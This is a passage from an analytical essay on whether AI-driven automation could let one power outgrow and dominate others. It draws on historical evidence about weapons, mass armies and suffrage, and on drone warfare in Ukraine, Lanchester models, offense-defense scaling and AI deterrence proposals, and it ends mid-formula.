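These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. In 96% of the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, a lead in AI quality was self-reinforcing, as it might be if AI did AI research. Five-eighths of the range he drew from for this effect produces such feedback, which would mean about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had it. By that count, nearly 80% of the runs with the feedback ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of those without it. The simulations don't show how likely the feedback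 is in reality. Sytsma also based the top of the range for this effect partly on earlier work that Davidson co-wrote, so the study is not a fully independent check on Davidson's argument.

Sytsma then let the follower restrict the leader's access to computing hardware and supply chains once the leader was five times as rich. Medium-strength restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of cases without self-reinforcing AI, but in only 6% with it. Acting earlier generally helped. A small community could not impose such restrictions, so it would depend on larger states to do so in time.

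The main model assumes that AI can do all human work and reliably does what its operators want. The model leaves out trade in goods, alliances and war.

### Energy, land and permits

Minerals are unlikely to stop an industrial explosion early. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's data, so even much more expensive ore would slow growth only slightly. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. If countries also chose not to burn coal and gas, having to build solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

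Energy and land become serious limits later, though perhaps not much later. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that robots could eventually use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, about 10,000 terawatts. People now use about 20 terawatts from all sources, so energy use would reach that level after nine doublings. Solar panels that converted a quarter of the sunlight into electricity would have to cover a fifth of the planet, equal to about two-thirds of its land. Some panels could float on the sea, but farming communities would face competition for land long before the ninth doubling.

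Permits could slow growth from the start. The five-year wait for an American grid connection is longer than Binder allows for the country's electricity output to double. An automated industry could build its own power stations, but those need permits too. In an interview with Forethought, Binder argued that output could still double roughly every year under heavy regulation, and that restraint is hard to sustain when countries compete. If one American state banned the robots, investors would move to another. Binder is probably right that a complete ban would be hard to maintain everywhere, but a delay of several years in the leading country could let others catch up.

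Authoritarian states might build faster than democracies. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether such a state could lose the race to AGI and still lead in industrial production. It could clear land without long appeals and hold down consumption to pay for factories. China already installs more than half of the world's new factory robots. But the Soviet Union stagnated despite decades of heavy investment, because so much of that investment was wasted, and democracies have built very quickly in wartime. Communities have little to gain from a faster authoritarian state in any case, since the power to approve factories quickly also lets a government seize villagers' fields quickly.

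### A community that stays the same size

Suppose a self-sufficient region produces a thousandth of the world's output, and its people are content to keep living as they do. If the rest of the world doubles its output every year, the region's share falls to about a millionth in ten years, but its people still have the same food, houses and electricity.

They might even find it easier to provide for themselves. In the mining town, households fell short because they had to pay to maintain and replace their robots. If mass production cut the price of a robot from $20,000 to $2,000, the amount each household spends on upkeep and sets aside for replacement would fall from $250 a month to $25. Each household would then have $675 a month without the mine, more than the $600 it needs. This works only if the makers are still willing to sell to the town.

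But the region would be at a growing disadvantage in lawsuits, elections and competition for land. Nobody can manufacture more land, so rents could rise far beyond what residents could pay from a constant income. Residents who owned their land securely, though, could lease out a small part and live very well.

### What to measure

Several measurements could show whether one country is starting to outgrow the rest:

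- Human hours per robot, including the hours that go into parts, mines and power stations. If the stock of robots doubles in two years but still needs just as many people, it is an ordinary boom. If the hours fall towards zero, the loop is closing.
- How much costs fall each time production doubles. Researchers need this for robots and also for factories and power plants, because whichever improves most slowly could hold back the rest.
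- The time other countries take to copy a new robot or factory process, compared with the robot doubling time.
- Each bloc's share of the world's robots, chips and electricity. A share above half, together with tighter limits on exports, would match the conditions in Davidson's argument.
- The strength of the feedback in Sytsma's model, especially how much wider use improves AI and how much of the extra income goes into hardware.

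Companies already have most of the data on costs and working hours, but they have little reason to publish it. Governments could require large robot makers to report it, just as the US Census Bureau asks firms what they buy, and could publish the results every year. The American input-output tables that Binder used are nine years old, which would be far too out of date for an industry that doubled every year.

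## Have cheap weapons spread political power in the past?

A region whose economy falls far behind could still keep some power if its people were hard to coerce. In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell argued that this depends largely on what weapons cost. He expected despotism in ages when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, but thought "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple.

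Orwell called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. The flintlock musket was fairly effective and so simple that people could make it almost anywhere, and he thought this made the American and French revolutions possible. Later rifles were more complex, but they were cheap and easy to smuggle. He argued that every advance after that helped the state against the individual. Sachdeva's *Suffrage (voting right) and the widespread availability of cheap and easy-to-use firearms* quotes the historian Carroll Quigley, who likewise attributed twentieth-century democracy to the spread of the handgun and rifle.

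Weapons could give ordinary people power in two ways, which Orwell doesn't separate. One is armed resistance, which makes it harder to rule people against their will. The other is military need, when a ruler can't fight without a great many soldiers and has to offer them something in return. A farmer who keeps a rifle at home can resist even if the army never needs him. The ruler may still need a conscript who has to hand in his rifle every evening and so can't resist much on his own.

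Ancient Athens does not fit Orwell's rule. A trireme, the standard Greek warship, cost far more than an ordinary citizen could afford, so by that rule it should have favoured the rich. But each ship needed about 170 rowers, many of them poor citizens. One Athenian critic of democracy conceded that the poor deserved their political power because they moved the ships.

### How many soldiers a ruler needs

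The sociologist Stanislav Andreski developed the argument about military need in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His military participation ratio is the share of a population that serves in the armed forces. A kingdom of a million people that relies on 5,000 knights has a ratio of 0.5%, and one that conscripts 100,000 men has a ratio of 10%. Andreski expected a higher ratio to reduce inequality, other things being equal, because rulers have to treat people better when they need them to fight. He separately considered how easily rulers could suppress an unarmed population.

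According to Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), Andreski believed that growing armed forces make a society more hierarchical and that war extends state control over the economy. People in a mass army might therefore gain a fairer share of wealth but have less political power.

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, investigated what made very large armies possible. They collected data on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. The working-paper version by Onorato and colleagues covers 443 cases of a great power being at war in a given year, with these averages:

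| Century | Army size in wartime | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Infantry carried firearms throughout these four centuries, but the share of the population in the army hardly changed for the first three centuries. Firearms alone evidently didn't make rulers need a larger part of their population as soldiers.

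Onorato and colleagues think the main obstacle to mass armies was supply. An army of millions would starve if it lived off the surrounding land. Railways could carry enough food and ammunition for an army that size, and the telegraph let generals command it. From 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, great powers fielded about 2 million more troops on average and mobilised an extra 2.1% of their populations. After 1970, around the time cruise missiles became effective, the mobilised share fell by about 2 percentage points. States could now strike from a distance, so they had less use for mass armies.

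The data show no clear jump after the French Revolution. This fits poorly with the common view, which James (2023) repeats, that the mass armies after 1789 made both war and politics more democratic. Revolutionary France did briefly conscript rich and poor alike, but Napoleon went back to letting wealthy men pay for a replacement.

The evidence that railways led to large armies is fairly good. Onorato and colleagues cite research showing that governments expecting a war tended to nationalise their railways without building more of them, which suggests that railways were not just a result of military plans. But the railway results are sensitive to leaving out both world wars, which were exceptional conflicts. The evidence on missiles is weaker, because the paper has no similar check for them and great powers have fought few wars since 1970.

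These findings weaken Orwell's rule. Railways were expensive and complex, but they made rulers need more people than muskets had.

### Did soldiers get the vote?

If military need leads rulers to make concessions, voting rights should follow mass conscription. Britain fits this pattern well, having introduced conscription in 1916 and given the vote to nearly all men in 1918. Until then, about two in five men had lacked it. Italy's 1912 reform even gave the vote to illiterate men in their twenties if they had done military service.

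Other countries fit less well. The conscription dates below are from Onorato and colleagues, who call conscription universal once property owners are not exempt and nobody can pay someone else to serve in their place.

| Country | Universal conscription | Nearly all men could vote nationally |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia | 1813 | 1871, for the German parliament |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
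| Russia | 1874 | 1917, for an assembly the Bolsheviks closed after a day |
| France | 1905 | 1848 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
| Britain | 1916 | 1918 |
| United States | 1917 | By the 1850s, for white men |
| China | 1953 | No competitive national elections |

In France and the United States, the vote came before conscription. Austria, Japan, Prussia and Russia conscripted men for roughly 40 to 60 years before letting nearly all of them vote. These delays don't rule out an effect of war itself, because a war puts more pressure on a government than a conscription law does. But the Netherlands stayed out of the First World War and still gave all men the vote in 1917, and women in New Zealand had been voting since 1893 without being conscripted.

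Military service may win people political rights, but the causation may also run the other way. Onorato and colleagues find that democracies mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their population than other states in comparable circumstances. They read this as a sign that political rights make it easier to mobilise people.

Some groups gained very little from military service. Hundreds of thousands of Black Americans served in the First World War, but southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. Yagil Levy uses the term "convertibility" for a group's ability to turn military service into rights and other rewards. A ruler may need a group's soldiers and still give the group nothing if its members can't organise or refuse to serve.

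Rulers can also make concessions to the army alone. In *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni model an elite that builds a strong army to stay in power and then has to make concessions to it or risk a coup. If the army is small and separate from everyone else, only the soldiers gain leverage.

Another common claim is that conscription makes leaders more reluctant to start wars, because more voters' families would suffer. Margulies, in *Drafting restraint*, calls the evidence for this inconclusive at best.

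The link with taxation is stronger. Onorato and colleagues cite research by Scheve and Stasavage that associates the mass wars of the twentieth century with more progressive taxes. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. One explanation is fairness, since a government that conscripts the poor finds it hard to defend not taxing the rich more. Another is that wars are expensive and rich people have more money to tax.

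Governments can reward people they need without giving them power. Japan created a welfare ministry in 1938, after the army lobbied for one, while the country was becoming less democratic. On this evidence, mass armies probably did more to expand taxation and welfare than voting rights, so they offer little reassurance about marginalisation.

However, political rights have outlasted the need for soldiers. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because it was sending 18-year-olds to Vietnam, and they kept the vote after conscription ended in 1973. The top income tax rate did fall, from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. This is consistent with military need having helped to keep it high, but economic ideas had also changed. The government still needed young voters as workers and taxpayers, so their experience doesn't show what would happen if it didn't need them at all.

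### Rifles, insurgents and nuclear bombs

Rifles helped some people stay independent, but they also helped conquerors. Ethiopia used imported rifles and artillery to defeat an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Two years later, at Omdurman in Sudan, a British-led army with machine guns and artillery killed more than 10,000 opponents and lost about 50 men. Eloranta and Hoffman write in *Cliometric Approaches to War* that centuries of warfare and invention had given Europeans a "comparative advantage in violence".

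Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only while there is no answer to it. Ethiopia's rifles were good enough against Italy in 1896, but Italy won when it attacked again in 1935 with poison gas and large numbers of aircraft.

Cheap weapons can also reach one small community before its neighbours. In early nineteenth-century New Zealand, Māori groups that had bought muskets from European traders attacked groups that had few or none. By some estimates, about 20,000 people died in the wars that followed.

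Rulers benefit from cheap weapons too. The University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* describes a study by Jacob Gerner Hariri and Asger Mose Wingender of how 29 types of weapon spread through every independent state from 1820 to 2010. Governments could use all of these weapons, from small arms to combat helicopters, against their own people. In Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development*, Wingender explains that cheaper and more effective arms let autocrats manage with less money and fewer loyal men, so they have less reason to offer representation in return for taxes or conscription. Threatened autocrats may also buy more weapons, which could explain part of the link between modern arms and autocracy, but the study is still evidence against the idea that falling prices mainly help ordinary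 people.

Insurgents with light weapons have nonetheless beaten very rich opponents, sometimes with foreign support. C4SS's *Bring on the Drones!*, an anarchist essay, celebrates a guerrilla army that defeated the world's most powerful military with sharpened sticks and bicycles. It omits the tanks and missiles that North Vietnam received from the Soviet Union and China. The Taliban, who retook Afghanistan in 2021, had long taken refuge in Pakistan. Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers fought for more than 25 years but lost completely in 2009.

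Even when insurgents win, power may pass to a different armed group. After winning in Afghanistan, the Taliban have held no national elections and have barred girls from secondary school. Unarmed protesters sometimes achieve more. They succeeded in East Germany in 1989 because the government still needed people who could refuse its orders, and its security forces declined to shoot.

Orwell's own test case was nuclear weapons. Because the bomb was so expensive, he expected two or three "monstrous super-states" to divide the world and the outlook for subject peoples to become still more hopeless. He was right that nuclear powers would avoid large-scale war with one another, but wrong about subject peoples, since most colonies became independent over the next few decades. The United States, Britain and France have also held competitive elections for as long as they have had the bomb.

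Orwell wrongly assumed that a weapon that can destroy a country can also be used to govern it. France tested its first nuclear bomb in the Algerian desert in 1960, during a war against Algerian rebels, yet Algeria became independent in 1962. Nuclear bombs are no use for searching houses, guarding polling stations or arresting strike leaders. Governments still need police and soldiers for that, or machines that could replace them.

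### The "robot lords"

Noah Smith (2014), in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, argued that such machines would end several centuries in which rulers needed ordinary people with guns. Quartz's version, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, begins in 1400, when the best fighters were mounted noblemen who had trained all their lives. Guns let a farmer with two weeks' training shoot one of them off his horse, so success in war came to depend more on motivating large numbers of people. Smith thinks that even Stalin and Mao had to win popular support, and that their regimes softened once people had seen through them.

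Autonomous drones could remove this constraint if they became cheaper than infantry at any scale, and their owners could then ignore public opinion permanently. Smith thinks this would also defeat the usual answer to mass unemployment, taxing the rich to pay everyone else, because rich people with robot armies could refuse to pay. He used the phrase "robot lords" again in his 2026 Noahpinion essay on AI companies' profits.

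His history is oversimplified. Guns were in wide use for centuries before most Europeans could vote, and kings used cannon to destroy the castles of rebellious nobles and concentrate power in their own hands. The figures on army size suggest that great powers needed a really large share of their people in their armies for only about a century. But the forecast depends only on rulers still needing people to use force, and on drones being able to end that need, so it could hold even if guns did not create democracy.

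Drones are themselves cheap, as Ukraine's use of them against a larger army shows. Welsh, a blogger, worries that robot armies could end egalitarian societies, but says they might not if ordinary people can easily build effective drones and governments can't stop them. He also says it matters who makes the weapons as well as who fights. In his account of the War of 1812, America's scattered gunmakers couldn't compete with centralised factories. Drone builders today could have the same trouble because they need motors, magnets, batteries and chips from the same few suppliers as robot builders.

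Cheap autonomous weapons would therefore help people resist rule by force, as Orwell's reasoning suggests. But by Andreski's reasoning, they would also let the government stop bargaining with those people, because it would no longer need them as soldiers.

A simple model shows how these effects compare. Suppose each side has B dollars to spend on weapons that cost c each, and N people willing to fight for it. If each weapon needs k people to operate and maintain it, the number of weapons a side can use is the smaller of

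B/c and N/k

Suppose a rebellious region has $100 million and 100,000 willing fighters, while the government has $1 billion but only 20,000 loyal soldiers. Every weapon costs $1,000.

| People needed per weapon | Region's usable weapons | Government's usable weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a rifle, or a drone with its own pilot) | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

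The government can't usefully spend most of its money on rifles, because each rifle needs one person to carry it and the government has too few people. But when one person can run a hundred drones, the number of drones each side has depends on its money, so the government has ten times as many as the region. If the price of a drone then falls from $1,000 to $100 and the number of people needed per drone also falls tenfold, both sides have ten times as many drones as before, and the region is still outnumbered ten to one.

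The model treats all weapons as equal and leaves out terrain, skill and the advantages of defending. An outnumbered region might still be able to do enough damage to deter an attack. But the model shows why a drone's price is a poor guide to who benefits from it. The number of pilots, mechanics and factory workers each drone needs, and whether those people could refuse to help, matter more.

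## Could a small community deter or resist an automated military?

An outnumbered region can try to stay independent by defeating the attacker's forces, deterring an attack, or relying on a stronger ally for protection. Defeating the attacker takes by far the most machines and people. Deterrence requires only a threat of enough damage to outweigh what the attacker would gain from conquest, and protection requires an ally with both the means and a reason to help.

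No army is mostly automated yet. If a large state had one, communities of different sizes could probably hope for roughly this:

| Aim | Town | Region of several million | Small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat the attacker | No | Only if the attacker is busy elsewhere | Only with a great deal of foreign help |
| Make conquest too costly | Against a gang, but not an army | Possibly, with difficult terrain and large stocks | Yes, and most small states plan for this |
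| Survive under protection | Yes, and it is usually the only option | Yes, normally through its own state | Yes, through alliances |

Money alone doesn't enable a small community to deter or resist a stronger military. Kuwait was very rich in August 1990, when Iraq overran it in about two days. A US-led coalition drove the Iraqis out seven months later, partly because other countries cared who controlled Kuwait's oil.

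### How much numbers count

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for how two forces wear each other down. Let A and B be the number of fighters or machines on each side, and a and b their effectiveness, meaning how many opponents each one destroys in a given time. If all of them can aim at any opponent, then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Under Lanchester's square law, if two sides have A and B machines with effectiveness a and b, the difference aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the fight, and the side with the larger term wins. Because the formula squares numbers but not effectiveness, a side outnumbered three to one needs machines nine times as effective to fight to a draw.

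If 3,000 drones fight 1,000 equally good ones, the larger force destroys the entire smaller force and has √(3,000² − 1,000²), or about 2,828, left. It loses only about 172 drones because it has more weapons firing and each of its drones attracts less fire.

Lanchester's linear law covers duels and unaimed fire, where numbers matter less than when several units can aim at the same target. If 3,000 drones fought 1,000 equally effective ones under this law, the larger force would finish with 2,000. The smaller force could draw if its drones were three times as effective. Drones that explode on their targets may be closer to the linear law, since each can destroy at most one target. If so, cheap disposable drones suit an outnumbered side better than expensive reusable ones.

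The square law also gives towns a strong reason to fight together. An attacker with 3,000 drones can beat eight towns with 1,000 drones each, one after another, and fight a ninth to a draw. Three of those towns fighting together would have matched the attacker at the start.

Recorded battles give these laws little support. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites an R² of 0.99 for the square law at Iwo Jima in 1945 (1 is a perfect fit, and 0 means the equation explains nothing). But the linear law scored 0.90 on the same battle, and the daily records cover only American troops, so a good fit is easy to achieve.

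Kursk, the 1943 tank battle, is a better test because daily records exist for both sides. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the basic Lanchester laws fits well or consistently beats the others. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, describe another study that split Kursk into four phases. The laws then reached an R² of about 0.8, but so did a model that ignored the size of the armies and used only the average losses in each phase. Pincombe and colleagues also found that for most of the battle, the amount of German small-arms fire was unrelated to the number of German soldiers fighting. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine separate tests in a row that failed to establish the square law.

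Counting drones isn't enough to work out a town's chances, because terrain, surprise, supplies and competent commanders can outweigh numbers, and the square law ignores them all. The law is still a useful warning that a community shouldn't expect slightly better machines to make up for having far fewer.

### Ukraine's drone war

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence so far of what cheap drones can do for a weaker side. Russia has more than four times as many people as Ukraine but has failed to conquer it in nearly five years of full-scale war. In October 2026 Russia lost 27 square kilometres more than it gained, according to Institute for the Study of War figures compiled in *Russia's Army Bleeds Faster Than Ever and Still Walks Backwards* (Boserup, 2026). Ukraine's General Staff counted 54,400 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded that month, its highest monthly figure of the war,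 though armies have reasons to overcount enemy losses. Drones now threaten anyone moving near the front, at distances of up to 30 kilometres.

The drones are very cheap compared with what they destroy. A basic first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, costs roughly $500, while a modern tank costs several million dollars. Even if 20 drones miss for every one that destroys a $3 million tank, the attacker has spent only about $10,000 on drones. That excludes the cost of pilots, scouts and mechanics, but the attacker could spend much more and still spend less than the tank cost.

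Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones were responsible for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian minister, later claimed that drones alone had hit more than 800,000 Russian targets in 2026. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* calls such figures hard to verify. Fedorov's count also includes everything from single soldiers to headquarters, so it can't be converted into a share of losses.

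Ukraine also strikes far behind the front. Russia reported intercepting more than 43,000 drones in the summer of 2026, up from 7,700 the summer before, according to *Retaliatory Strikes* by the Ukrainian outlet UA.News. The outlet also cites the International Energy Agency's finding that Russia refined about 30% less oil in June than a year earlier, and counts 3,594 flight restrictions at Russian airports between January and October. That is a lot of damage and disruption for a weaker country to inflict on a stronger one, but it hasn't made Russia stop. UA.News concedes that the strikes haven't yet produced any public pressure on the Kremlin, and Russia has stepped up its attacks on Ukraine's power grid.

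Estimates of Ukraine's drone production differ widely. President Zelensky said in July that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and is aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*), but he may have meant what factories could make with enough funding. Independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production* put actual output at about 4 million in 2025 and 5 to 6 million in 2026. A serving soldier and former member of parliament expects 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*).

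It isn't clear whether Russia or Ukraine makes more drones. Ukrainian intelligence puts Russian output at 1.2 to 1.8 million a year, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque*. But UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* cites a November Financial Times report that Russia plans to make 3.5 million FPV drones in 2026 and Ukraine at least 3 million.

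That report also describes how the supply of parts limits cheap weapons. Many drones now trail a thin optical fibre so that jammers can't cut their link to the pilot. Demand from both armies and from data centres has raised the price of good fibre from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, so the fibre for one long-range FPV drone can cost almost $1,000, twice as much as a basic drone. China makes more than half of the world's fibre. Russia buys it in bulk through direct agreements with Chinese suppliers, while Ukraine relies on hundreds of firms and middlemen. Ukraine's drone makers also need imported motors and magnets, as a town's robot workshop would.

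Foreign money matters at least as much. Ukraine asked its partners for $60 billion in military support and investment in 2026, and the European Union has approved loans of up to $104 billion. Meanwhile, Russia is catching up. Dowling describes Russia's attempt to expand its elite drone units under a central command in *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization*, and Boserup reports that Russia has appointed a general to copy Ukraine's use of ground robots.

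In Ukraine, cheap machines have stopped a much larger army, but this took a country of 30 million people or so, a large army, millions of drones a year and dozens of foreign backers. When judging whether a town could do the same, the scale of that effort matters more than its success. If Ukraine makes 5 million drones a year, or about one for every six people, a town of 10,000 would make about 1,700 a year at the same rate. In November, Russia reported shooting down 1,336 Ukrainian drones in a single night, and those were mostly larger, long-range ones.

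Ukraine, too, still needs people to fight. According to Boserup, it is short of infantry, and 200,000 soldiers are absent without leave. This dependence on people is a serious weakness today, but it also means Ukraine's government needs its people's consent to fight, which a government with a fully automated army would not need.

### When more weapons help the defender

Doubling both sides' forces may change the outcome of a conflict, even though the ratio between them stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that growing investment by both sides often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Their simplest example is an invasion.

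In a hypothetical example, a border has ten crossing points, each with room for at most 1,000 fighters per side. To break through at a crossing, the attacker needs twice as many fighters as the defender has there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker fills as many crossings as it can.

| Fighters on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
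|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

When forces are small, the attacker exploits gaps in the defender's line. Large forces give the defender enough fighters to cover every point, and the attacker can't fit in enough extra fighters to overwhelm them.

The model is more encouraging for small communities than it first appears, because the number of fighters a defender needs depends on how many points it has to cover. The defender's 5,000 fighters would also stop the first assault by an army ten times as large, since only 1,000 attackers fit at each point. But the defenders at those points would die stopping it, and a larger army could send a second wave. The community would then need reserves, or factories that replace its losses as fast as the attacker replaces its own.

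Missiles seem to follow a different pattern. If A missiles attack, D interceptors defend, each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each missile that gets past hits with probability Q, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

With one interceptor per missile, P at 90% and Q at 100%, about 10 of 100 missiles hit, and about 100 of 1,000, so more weapons on both sides mean more hits. Russia's air defences may be in this position. La Nación's *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* quotes Thomas Withington of RUSI, whose rule of thumb is that 10% of attacking drones get through. On that rule, the night with 1,336 reported interceptions would also have brought nearly 150 hits.

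Defensive drones might eventually break this pattern. Unlike interceptor missiles, they can wait in the air, coordinate and go after several attackers in turn, so a defender with enough of them might leave no gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain. In the meantime, growth in drone numbers probably favours attackers, and 150 hits would threaten a small town more than a large country because the town may have only one water plant and one hospital. The town's best protection could be to have fewer targets worth hitting, for instance by putting solar panels on a thousand roofs instead of building one power station.

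Computer security offers small communities better prospects. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of it, a program has a fixed number of flaws, and an attacker can use only those the defender hasn't found and fixed. Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side independently finds 10, the attacker can use about nine. If each finds 50, the attacker can use about 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to about nine, and if the defender finds all 100, the attacker can use none, however rich it is.

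A town has to install security fixes, but others can find the flaws for it, just as a hospital can benefit from Mythos without having access to it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which deals with organisations that lag in computer security, points out that the hopeful long-run result assumes companies will invest in defence. The model also adds no new flaws during the contest, whereas real software changes constantly. The town also faces a trade-off in choosing software, because widely used software gets more scrutiny but a flaw in it exposes every town that uses it at once.

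Defenders have less hope in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it.

### Nuclear deterrence and AI

The most influential proposal for preventing any state from using AI to dominate the others is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state would see a rival with vastly more powerful AI as a threat to its survival, whether or not the rival could control that AI. The state would therefore sabotage the rival's project before it got that far, covertly if possible, or by cyberattack or even bombing. Knowing this, each side would hold back.

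*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that this kind of deterrence risks military escalation. If developers made their projects very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. There is also no agreement on how capable an AI project must be before a rival may attack it, whereas a missile launch is easy to recognise. A government that guesses wrong could start a war over an ordinary data centre.

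Small communities can't take part in mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), because they lack the means to sabotage a superpower's project. They might still gain a lot from it, since great powers that keep one another in check leave everyone else more freedom. But a small country that hosts a large data centre would become a target, and great powers might use the same reasoning to forbid smaller ones from building strong AI at all.

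AI could also weaken existing nuclear deterrence, which works only if enough weapons survive a surprise attack to strike back. Better analysis of sensor data might reveal submarines and mobile launchers. AI-assisted hacking might disrupt the orders to fire, and an automated industry might build huge numbers of interceptors.

To make an attack safe, though, all of this would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose a state has 100 warheads, a surprise attack destroys 95, and missile defences stop each of the remaining five with 90% probability. The chance that at least one gets through is

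1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

If an attack destroys 99 of a state's 100 nuclear weapons and the attacker's defences have a 99% chance of stopping the last one, the chance that it gets through falls to 1%. A reckless leader might accept that risk, but would have to trust estimates that nobody can test properly without starting the war. Nuclear deterrence is therefore likely to outlast the first large military advantages from AI, though it is less secure for states with small arsenals.

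Kaushik Basu, an economist at Cornell University, argues from history against letting one country have the strongest AI. In a 2026 column for Mint, an Indian business newspaper, he points out that the only use of atomic bombs in war came while the United States had a monopoly on them. Restraint took hold after the Soviet Union and others got the bomb, and he thinks the same may be true of AI.

It is a good argument against a monopoly, but it rests on one case. The United States remained the only nuclear power for four years after bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki and didn't use the bomb again, so something besides fear of retaliation must have restrained it. Only nine states have the bomb, so the record gives some support to having several strong AI powers but very little evidence about having thousands. Basu wants the United States and China to reach a global agreement. He also wants a tax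 on extreme wealth because he fears that a few very rich people could use AI to end democracy.

### What small states can do without nuclear weapons

Most small states that face a stronger neighbour combine several protections. Finland, with about 5.6 million people, trains most of its young men as soldiers, keeps a large reserve and has civil defence shelters for most of its population. It joined NATO in 2023 because, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it no longer wanted to rely only on its own forces.

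A reserve army is less of a deterrent to an attacker that risks only machines, but shelters, food stocks and spare parts are still as useful. Robots could help a small country most where it is short of people, for example by digging shelters, repairing power lines and carrying supplies under fire.

Making something that others need can also help protect a small country. A war over Taiwan could wreck the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips, cutting off the attacker's supply along with everyone else's. This protection lasts only until the attacker builds its own factories or no longer needs the chips. A region can't create such an industry at will, but outsiders have some reason to care what happens to a region that already has a specialised industry or an important port.

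Iceland has no army and relies for defence on NATO allies that value its location in the North Atlantic. A town similarly relies on its country's army, but that army may also be the one it has most reason to fear.

### The danger of many armed communities

Every community that arms itself against a distant power also becomes able to attack its neighbours. Suppose 100 self-governing towns have 250 shared borders among them, and each border has a 0.1% chance of war in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one war in a year is

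1 − 0.999^250 ≈ 22%

No one knows the real figure per border, and good courts or a common government could bring it close to zero. But the calculation shows why peaceful neighbours may still want a higher authority to keep order. New Zealand's musket wars in the early nineteenth century show how badly things can go when cheap weapons spread unevenly.

Automated weapons add a risk of accidents, because they may react to one another faster than people can intervene. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine twentieth-century history happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier choice. A town council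 with a drone fleet could have less time than that and no experienced staff to question a false alarm.

Shifting the balance only part of the way towards defence may not help, at least between states. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do best when defence is very strong, because they need few weapons to stay safe. A strong advantage for attackers is worse because war becomes likely, but the wars tend to be short and small. States do worst in between, when they have to spend heavily on weapons and any wars are large.

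Pathogens are a much more dangerous deterrent than drones. A small community might see a biological weapon as a cheap substitute for a nuclear one, but an outbreak could kill its own people and spread to uninvolved countries. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable AI might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed by a somewhat weaker one. People who support arming every town with drones can consistently oppose giving any town biological weapons.

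### Why a strong actor would attack at all

Conquest would have to gain the attacker more than it costs. Let V be the value of what the attacker wants, d the share of it that fighting destroys, C the cost of the attack, H the cost of holding the place afterwards and R the cost of how others respond. Conquest pays only if

(1 − d)V > C + H + R

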